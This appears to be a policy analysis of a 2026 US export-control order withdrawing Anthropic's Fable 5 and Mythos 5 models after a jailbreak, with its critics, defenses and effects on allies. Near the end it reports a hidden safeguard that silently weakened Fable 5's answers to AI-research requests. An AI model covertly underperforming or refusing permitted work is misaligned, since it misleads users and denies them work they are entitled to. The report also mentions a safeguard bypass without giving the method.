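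Trump made several statements about AI in the autumn that suggest different approaches. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. It could become another place where officials argue over releases, but a task force has no licensing power of its own, so it would still need a company's cooperation or a law like the export-control statute.

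In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The voluntary framework is compatible with both remarks, but a compulsory system, which he declined to authorize in his order, would be much harder to reconcile with the second.

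Amodei proposed such a system in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, months before a company had a nearly finished model to submit. Amodei suggested a further wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The June order has no such wait, because its 30 days apply only to models that a developer plans to release, and a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

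## The charge of ad hoc regulation and the government's defense

The law Amodei proposed in November would at least give developers written rules. There were none on June 12, and critics began complaining about that the same weekend. In a June 14 Substack post, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Thierer and Chilson (2026) argued that the order would slow down AI developers in general, not just Anthropic. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, and Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. R Street reposted press coverage of the post, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, so readers could easily mistake the argument for the institute's own position.

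The title refers to a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. Thierer and Chilson had opposed the proposal, and the administration backed away from it. They thought the June order was worse and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. A reader commenting on the post added that a real FDA is mostly a path to approval, which is slow but can be planned around, whereas the June order had only the power to recall.

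Thierer and Chilson argued that because all software has flaws that need patching, officials could find a reason to act against any model. The government had not explained which flaws would make it act. A developer therefore couldn't protect itself by meeting a requirement, and could lower its risk only by releasing less or later. They predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" and that the public would go without useful tools.

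The charge of ad hoc regulation depends on whether developers can predict what the government will do. The administration says that it restricted Anthropic because Amodei refused a request, and that other companies can avoid restrictions by agreeing to such requests. But Anthropic was restricted even though, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted, it had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it on the risks before the launch.

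The charge of ad hoc regulation consists of four claims: that the government had no published standard, gave no reasons, singled out one company and offered no way to appeal. The record from June 12 to June 30 supports some of these claims much better than others.

### No published standard

In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judged the order by basic requirements of the rule of law: people should be able to find out what the rules are, and they should know them before they act. Frazier wrote that a few scholars had suggested officials might one day use export controls against AI models, but that the possibility had not influenced what AI companies did.

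Anthropic could have known that a letter like Lutnick's was possible. The rule on military intelligence was public, and BIS guidance described is-informed letters as one way the agency might warn companies about diversion. HSF Kramer noted that BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 over exports to China.

But an AI developer can know that a letter is possible without knowing how to avoid one. Nvidia can measure a chip's performance and check who is buying it. The regulation's test for AI models, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, has no comparable measure, because it doesn't specify how capable a model must be, or how serious a jailbreak, before Commerce acts.

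Lutnick did not set out a standard in his later letters either. He gave no criteria for trusted partners on June 26, and on June 30 he referred only to the risks "now presented" by the models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) pointed out that the criteria were again unclear when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The August framework is still secret. Thierer and Chilson were right that a standard was missing in June, and developers outside the White House meetings are hardly better off now.

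Kate Koren, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), had called the June 26 letter only an interim step. The letter's list of approved organizations works for a product like Mythos 5, which was always meant for a few customers, but it doesn't help a company that wants to sell to everyone.

### No stated reasons

Thierer and Chilson blamed the shutdown on the "non-public, unexplained concerns of a few government officials". This description was already somewhat out of date, because Sacks had published his account the day before. Sacks also answered Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that if a bypass lets someone operate a cyberweapon, it is hard to call it anything but serious.

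The government's side offered a reason, but not one that anyone could check or rely on. Sacks's account was secondhand, and Lutnick cited legal provisions without explaining how the models met them. Frazier noted that the public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than from the government.

Unnamed officials then added other reasons, including suspected Chinese access and the need to harden government systems first. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the move "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. Several reasons that don't fit together help a developer little more than none, because it would have to guard against all of them and can't control how well the government has secured its own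 computers.

Officials could reasonably have kept the jailbreak technique secret, because publishing it would have helped attackers. That doesn't explain why they also didn't say what level of ability worried them, which they could have disclosed without revealing the technique.

### One company singled out

Frazier argued that like cases should be treated alike, so if advanced hacking ability justified the order, Commerce should have been sending letters to other companies too. Rozenshtein wrote that, three days after the order, the government reportedly had no plans to do so for models with comparable abilities. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, gave a practical reason why this mattered in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026): "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Attackers who lose access to one model can switch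 to another.

The administration's answer is that Mythos was the first model to cross the government's capability threshold, so there were no comparable models to treat the same way. This was hard to believe in mid-June, when the threshold was known only from an anonymous official's remark. It became more credible later that month, when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 too. Frazier and other early critics could not have foreseen that request, but it weakens their claim considerably. Officials seem to have been worried about a level of ability, whichever company reached it.

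Officials still made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. Kahn (2026), the AI editor of Fortune, linked Anthropic's trouble to its failure to play by the administration's rules, noting that Amodei had not courted Trump as other technology executives had. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI agreed, so officials never needed an order. OpenAI also had much less to lose by agreeing, because it hadn't yet put its model on sale. The case for favoritism would be strong if OpenAI had refused and still received no order.

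### The retaliation argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, went further than the other critics. On June 18 it filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, and described the export controls as the next step in the same campaign to punish an uncooperative company. It pointed out that the administration offered everyone else a light, voluntary process while imposing an order on Anthropic.

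EFF had some support for this, since Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The two courts hearing the Pentagon cases have since reached different conclusions, but neither was considering the export order.

The evidence against retaliation is stronger. Hegseth's department did not issue the order. Sacks wrote that anyone connecting it to the earlier disputes was wrong, and Bessent, who took Amazon's warning, had been working to repair relations with Anthropic. None of the reported terms of Lutnick's letters concerned autonomous weapons or surveillance, the subjects of the Pentagon dispute. Officials gave the models back in 18 days, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. If they had wanted revenge for Anthropic's position in that dispute, they would probably have demanded a concession on it first.

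A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Officials were already irritated with Anthropic, which probably made them quicker to turn a request into an order. That would be favoritism even if nobody meant to punish the company. EFF thought the public lost out whether the order was a punishment or a mistake.

### What defenders lost

The security leaders who wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend were more concerned with their own work than with Anthropic's rights. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet engineer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's AI officer. Nguyen's signature is notable because the NSA was reportedly one of the agencies pressing for controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that people from companies such as Google and Adobe also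 signed, but as individuals.

The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) argued that defenders lost most from the order. Attackers could turn to other models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, which were only months behind the best American models. Defenders at ordinary companies needed the strongest tools available to fix old code before attackers got to it. The letter said the government had taken the best models from them "without any real risk to justify it".

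Two of the letter's arguments are in tension. The signers wrote that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, but also that it was dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders. Defenders lose little if other models are about as good, because they can switch. They lose a lot if the Mythos models are much better, but then the public would also lose a lot if attackers got hold of them. The government has a similar problem, because the more dangerous it believed the models to be, the more it was taking from the people patching American software.

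Fable 5 was not a great loss to security specialists, because it refused most security work. It could still write secure code and fix known flaws, which helps ordinary programmers a lot. Specialists lost more with Mythos 5, but few organizations had it.

Some of the signers had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, according to an Eastern Herald report cited in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the fear in April was that attackers would get an unrestricted model, and the model Anthropic sold in June had restrictions.

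The signers disagreed about whether AI needs regulation. If the government was going to regulate models, they wanted it to rely on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and do no more than safety required. By almost any reading, the June order falls short on democratic process and on time to fix problems. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the order met the condition on scientific evaluations, because the government has not published its evaluation.

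### The government's defense

The White House called the order "a last resort", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy. Officials maintain that Anthropic refused to act, but even if it did, the government issued the order about a day after Jassy's warning, which left little time to try other measures.

The government still had milder options. Lutnick could have controlled only Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed, and left Mythos 5 with the partners Anthropic had chosen for security work. He could also have set an end date, which would have required him to justify extending the controls. Instead he restricted both models indefinitely, then spent two weeks working out how to restore access to Mythos 5 for some of the same organizations.

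The need for speed is a better defense. Writing a regulation with public comments takes months, while a jailbreak can spread online in hours, and patching the safeguards afterward doesn't help people whose systems attackers have already broken into. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, said at the July House hearing that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. If officials honestly believed on June 12 that a foreign intelligence service could soon use Amazon's technique, waiting for a rulemaking would have been irresponsible.

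However, an emergency only justifies acting first and explaining later. A US federal judge, for example, can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice", and almost six months later the government has not published the findings behind it.

Supporters of the order can also point out that it lasted only 18 days. No agency could have written a rule in that time, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer. By July the government and both companies were praising their collaboration, although Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described an avoidable scramble behind the scenes.

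Nobody knew on June 12 that the shutdown would be short, so customers had to plan for an open-ended one. Legion, the legal software company, filed a lawsuit before the controls ended. Anthropic also had the resources to send its senior engineers to Washington and hold daily talks with several agencies. A developer with 50 employees might have waited much longer for the controls to end.

Kessler also offered deterrence as a defense at the hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June 2 executive order. The answer was honest but odd, because in mid-July agencies had not finished designing that path. It also casts doubt on whether the system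 is voluntary, which HSF Kramer had already called the real question for industry.

At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

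There is a reasonable argument behind that remark, though Kessler did not spell it out. Models improve every few months, so a published threshold could be out of date before it took effect. Developers might also tune a model to land just under it. Discretion avoids both problems, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on which officials are involved. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Thomas Lind, the national cyber director's head of policy, planned to leave, taking more technical expertise out of the administration. A written standard would be less vulnerable to such departures.

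### Whether to have the power, and how to use it

Much of the argument in June mixed up two questions. One is whether the government should be able to stop a model's release at all. The other is whether a private export-control letter, sent on a Friday evening, was a sound way to do it.

Several commentators outside government agreed that it should have the power to block AI models but objected to how it used that power. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy, said the government must be able to "even block the deployment of advanced AI models in extraordinary situations" (MacKenzie, *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*). He thought this decision failed because officials had no clear process that applied consistently across the industry.

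William Reinsch, who once ran export controls as an under secretary of commerce, had more sympathy for the officials. He wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that uncontrolled access to the most advanced models is clearly dangerous, and that anyone who believes in a permanent technical fix is deluded. But he added that strict controls push buyers toward foreign alternatives, as he had seen with satellites and encryption. He saw no clearly better choice and recommended that the United States focus on staying ahead.

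Graylin and Rosenwasser considered export controls the wrong tool, writing in Lawfare that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They thought the United States could instead regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. All of these writers accepted that the government has a role in controlling dangerous models, but none fully endorsed what Commerce did on June 12.

| | Should the government be able to stop a release? | Was the June 12 order a sound way to do it? |
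|---|---|---|
| Thierer and Chilson | Opposed to FDA-style licensing, but want a law with clear standards and civilian control | No |
| Signers of the open letter | Divided on regulation | No |
| EFF | Limited rules may be justified | No |
| Carson | Yes, in extraordinary situations | No |
| Reinsch | Some control is needed | Doubtful, because strict controls tend to backfire |
| The administration | Says no license is required | Yes |

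Sacks made sure the June 2 order avoided mandatory licensing, which he thought would benefit the biggest companies. But ten days later Commerce required a license, and critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called the result a licensing system by another name. This may help explain why no standard has appeared, since officials who insist that they don't license models would find it awkward to publish the conditions for getting a license.

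Congress could settle both disputes with one law. Thierer and Chilson asked for one, as did Frazier and Rozenshtein, but they would probably disagree about its contents. Thierer and Chilson feared that the episode would lead to the pre-release licensing they had warned about, while Carson would presumably want any law to include a power to block.

### Whether companies have delayed models since June

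Thierer and Chilson predicted that companies would hold models back on their own because they feared an order. There is now some evidence on this, but the clearest delay since June doesn't fit the prediction, because OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The releases since then show little sign of that. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 went public. Anthropic had the most reason to be afraid, but it has still put two successors to Fable 5 on sale. OpenAI did pull a model in September, but because of worries about the model itself.

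Alex Stamos, who organized the open letter, had told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." Anthropic nevertheless relaxed its limits on vulnerability searches for Fable 5.1 in September.

One reason the prediction has not come true may be that delaying a release costs more than the small risk it avoids. If a developer sees a one in ten chance that a launch will end in an 18-day shutdown, its expected loss is about two days of sales. Holding the model back for a month to avoid that loss would make little sense while competitors kept releasing theirs. The calculation changes if the developer expects a much longer shutdown, or is so small that a shutdown could ruin it.

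Companies also lowered the risk by talking to officials before launch. This can cause delays too, since the framework allows up to 30 days for a review. Koren warned in the Reuters report carried by Hiru News that the longer American companies went without a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. If reviews now add weeks to each release, her concern still applies, even though companies are not hiding models out of fear.

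Release dates alone can't show whether this is happening. A model that goes on sale in November may have been ready in October, and companies rarely disclose when they finish one. To find out, Congress or an outside researcher would need to know when developers finished testing each model, submitted it to the government and released it, for several models before June 2026 and several after. Developers have all of these dates, and the government has at least the submission dates.

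## Effects on foreign users and allied governments

Organizations outside the United States lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, when American ones did, but many waited longer to get Mythos 5 back. Lutnick's June 26 letter restored access only for American organizations. Semafor reported that day that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. Some waited until well after the legal controls ended on June 30.

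### What foreign organizations lost

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, as saying that British hospitals were piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so no hospital can have come to depend on it. Mythos 5 was just as new, and some partners still had Mythos Preview. Foreign security teams mostly lost time, at a point when Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

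The order interrupted a negotiation between Anthropic and the European Union, whose cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is often counted among those cut off. An ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. The two sides were also negotiating how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Chatham House, however, wrote that the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it.

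Reports conflict on whether South Korean organizations had access to Mythos before the order. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had gained access. Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test* reported that work to connect them was still under way. SK Telecom must have had an account, since Anthropic closed it, but the others may not have had one.

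Europeans had also been waiting for access since April, before the US government imposed any restrictions. By May the European Commission had tried for weeks to get Mythos Preview without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic had picked mostly American partners, consulting US security agencies on about 40 of them. The June order added a legal barrier, which was harder for a foreign government to negotiate away than a company's choice of partners.

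### Appeals to Washington

During a visit to Ireland on Sunday, June 14, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to learn from it and diversify (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The same day, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

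Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his officials lobby the White House for an exemption over several days, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An administration official called exempting any country "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report excerpted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

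A US official later told Axios that Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone, which would explain the refusal. Anthropic could not serve Britons without putting the models back online, and it could identify Britons no more reliably than Americans. Officials also indicated to the Telegraph that they were more likely to lift the controls for all countries at once. They did so on June 30, after the exception for the American list.

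French politicians from rival parties treated the order as proof that Washington could cut Europe off. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputed this in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), pointing out that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone and that Americans lost access too. The order targeted foreigners because the only legal tool immediately available was export control, which restricts foreigners' access.

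Christakis thought nationality was a poor filter, because the order applied to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal. He also found the European anger ironic, because restricting a powerful model whose safeguards may have failed is the kind of safety measure Europe has championed.

This account is convincing for June 12 but fits June 26 less well, because from then on the government was letting Americans use Mythos 5 while keeping it from allies. Even so, the published terms contain no sign of hostility to Europe. Lutnick seems to have reopened the model first to the organizations he could check most easily.

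### The summit at Évian

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from June 15 to 17. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined them for a working lunch on the last day. Anthropic needed a license to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone at the lunch who was not American.

Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the rollout of advanced AI tools. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), he meant that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments; Herrera and Nolan took him to be talking about AI regulation. On either reading, the warning applied to the American controls as much as to European plans for a separate industry. Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards, and Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body.

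The other governments wanted access more than standards. A Reuters story in techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models for cyber defense. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that keeping these tools from allies was itself dangerous, because governments needed them to protect energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest, and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly.

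The G7 leaders' joint statement assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but it did not create a scheme for sharing models. Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list that included no foreign organizations. No such G7 scheme appears to have followed.

### South Korea and Japan

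Anthropic opened its Seoul office on June 17, five days after the order. Chris Cauri, its managing director of international, told reporters there that he was "very confident" the models would be available again within days. Fable 5 did not return until two weeks later.

The order did not stop the Korean government from working with Anthropic. The company announced partnerships with government agencies, universities and technology firms that week, according to a UPI story in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic opens Seoul office amid U.S. AI restrictions*, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. Korean developers saw an opportunity, though. Sung Kim, founder of the AI startup Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" on June 16 and said the country should become as self-reliant as possible, as Gordon reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source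 AI* (2026). South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses. A second supplier helps if the Commerce Department restricts only one company, but OpenAI is subject to the same export law as Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI was also limiting its newest model at the US government's request.

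### Mixed signals

On July 2, after the controls had ended, Chatham House argued that the government's changes of course were themselves bad for security. It attributed the changes to anxiety about China, uncertainty about what the models can do, and distrust of the partnerships needed to manage the models. It added that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared emergency, such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

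The last point is the strongest, because the order kept Britain's AI Security Institute from helping to test the repair. The complaint about unpredictability is also fair, although a government has to change course to correct a mistake.

The order also clashed with the administration's trade policy, which aims to get other countries to adopt American AI. Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance in 2013, compared the order to that episode. President Obama reassured Americans at the time that one surveillance program did not apply to US citizens, and foreign customers concluded that it applied to them. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry predicted similar damage from a rule that treats allies as adversaries. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that the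 administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that also affected allies.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Many American critics of the order worried that foreign customers would turn to Chinese models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a customer can keep a copy that no government can switch off. The Chinese developer Z.ai made this argument when it released GLM-5.2. Its shares rose more than 30 percent on June 15, though the new model itself may explain much of that rise.

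Usage figures seem at first to support the worry. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the top five places in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* puts their share at 46.4 percent of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, against 35.7 percent for American models.

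Gordon reported that Chinese models already held the top four places in the week of June 8. The order came on the evening of Friday, June 12, too late to explain that ranking. Price is a better explanation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much. Token counts also exaggerate the shift in business, because the same budget buys far more tokens from the cheaper supplier. Showing that the order made customers switch would require comparing foreign and American buyers before and after June 12, and no such comparison appears to be public.

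Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese models to be an attractive backup for some uses. He also told Axios that no country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider.

### What has changed since June

Two of the programs most often mentioned alongside the order predate it, though the order gave politicians a vivid argument for them. The European Commission published its technology sovereignty package on June 3, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years and no settled plan for financing it, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy the next day, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

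Some later steps reduce dependence on American companies. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and Germany's counterpart also changed vendors, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order probably had little to do with these contracts, since they are for data analysis and intelligence agencies rarely choose such a supplier in a few days. DW reported that German and French research institutes were also about to open a joint AI center, due to begin operating by the fourth quarter.

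Other steps brought allies closer to the United States. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized OpenAI model.

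On this evidence, allied governments want a bigger say and more suppliers, but few are trying to do without American models. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most products smaller companies sell as "sovereign" AI are also built on foreign technology. A French company can run such a product on its own servers and still depend on an American developer for the next version.

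### Which flaws a US-only list can fix

Defenders in different countries run much of the same software, so foreign users can benefit from Mythos 5 without having access to it. How much they benefit depends on which software contains the flaws it finds.

| Location of the flaw | Can a listed American organization get it fixed? | Who may stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code used everywhere, such as the Linux kernel | Yes, because anyone can read the code and install the fix | Anyone slow to install the fix |
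| A listed company's own product, sold abroad | Yes | Customers slow to install the fix |
| A foreign company's product with secret source code | Rarely | Its users, including Americans |
| Software that a foreign bank or utility wrote for itself | No | The organization, its customers and connected systems |
| A mistake in how a foreign organization set up its network | No | The organization and anyone connected to it |

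The first two rows cover much of the world's software. All three flaws Anthropic used as examples in April were in open-source code, so organizations on a US-only list could have found them and gotten them fixed for everyone.

A fix can make things worse for people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, which often leads them to the flaw. If American partners find flaws faster, foreign security teams have more fixes to test and install, and less time to do it. Opus 4.8 stayed available to them and can help repair a flaw that someone has already identified, so they don't need Mythos 5 for all of that work.

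The serious gap is in software that only a foreign organization can examine. An American bank whose employees carry Samsung phones, for example, does not have the source code that Samsung's engineers have. Damage can also spread from software that few Americans have heard of. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and the malware crippled companies around the world, including the American drugmaker Merck.

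### The case for a short list

Each added partner gives a hostile intelligence service another possible way to gain access, through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a hidden owner. Glasswing grew from 12 launch partners to about 200 organizations in two months. If each partner had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting a hostile service in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in a given year would be about 39 percent with 100 partners and 63 percent with 200. These figures are illustrative, but they show why officials could reasonably object to adding partners even if they trusted each one.

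Foreign partners may add risks that American ones don't. US agencies can investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one, and a foreign government could order a company under its control to share what the model finds. Whatever the facts of the SK Telecom dispute, it showed that officials and Anthropic could disagree about which companies were safe partners.

Anthropic's hosting of the model limits the damage from such a breach. An intruder would gain access to an account, which Anthropic could close, but not to the model's weights. However, the intruder would still know about any flaws they had already found, and a few serious ones could be enough for a major attack.

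This argument supports a short, selective list more than an all-American one. A spy could also gain access through the hundredth company on Annex A, and Lutnick let listed companies' foreign employees use the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had already tested Mythos, would probably have added less risk than many of those companies. Allied security agencies could also have used the model on their own governments' systems, which American partners were unlikely to examine. Including a few of these agencies would have closed some of the most dangerous gaps while adding only a handful of accounts to watch.

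## Anthropic's position as a safety company under a safety order

Anthropic's objection to the June 12 order was awkward. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking for a law that would let the government block or reverse the release of dangerous AI models. When the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, the company complied but said publicly that the decision was wrong.

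This looked like hypocrisy to critics. Judging the charge requires checking what Anthropic had promised and asked for before June 12, most of which is in its own documents.

### The record from January to June

In January Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He believed that within a year or two the world would face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By this he meant AI systems that had the talent of Nobel Prize winners in many fields and could produce anything from videos to weapons.

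A month later Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep those risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

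The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, pointed to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But it added that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

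Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The policy has no category for hacking.

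The policy therefore did not require Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April. Anthropic said so in a footnote to the model's system card, and attributed the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to the card, Anthropic first made the model widely available to its own staff on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. No public document connects the two events. Before that internal release, the company held a 24-hour safety review for the first time.

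Anthropic never promised to keep models of this class private. In April it wrote that it had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but that its eventual goal was for users to deploy such models safely "at scale". It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Releasing Fable 5 in June was consistent with that goal, so any complaint has to be about how soon the release came.

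Anthropic moved quickly. In its *Claude Opus 4.8* announcement on May 28, it told customers to expect Mythos-class models in the coming weeks, once stronger cybersecurity safeguards were in place. It filed to go public around June 1, the date of a story on the filing listed in The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). On June 9, nine weeks after the company withheld Mythos Preview, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use".

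### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness, without notifying the user, when the system classified a request as aimed at developing frontier language models. An outside AI researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Anthropic disclosed the practice in its system card.

Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and the company backed down on June 10, a day after the launch, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologized and said that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop these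 refusals altogether.

Anthropic's explanation for the policy matters more for June 12 than the policy itself. The company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden safeguards allowed it "to ship quickly with very few false positives". By its own account, it chose a worse safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It also corrected the mistake quickly once people complained. No official is on record as citing the incident two days later, but it can't have helped Anthropic when it asked officials to trust its judgment of a jailbreak.

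### What Amodei asked for on June 10

Anthropic had supported laws in three states requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that such laws were no longer enough. His main evidence was Mythos Preview. He wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which frontier models must pass technical tests and the government can block or reverse the release of any that fail.

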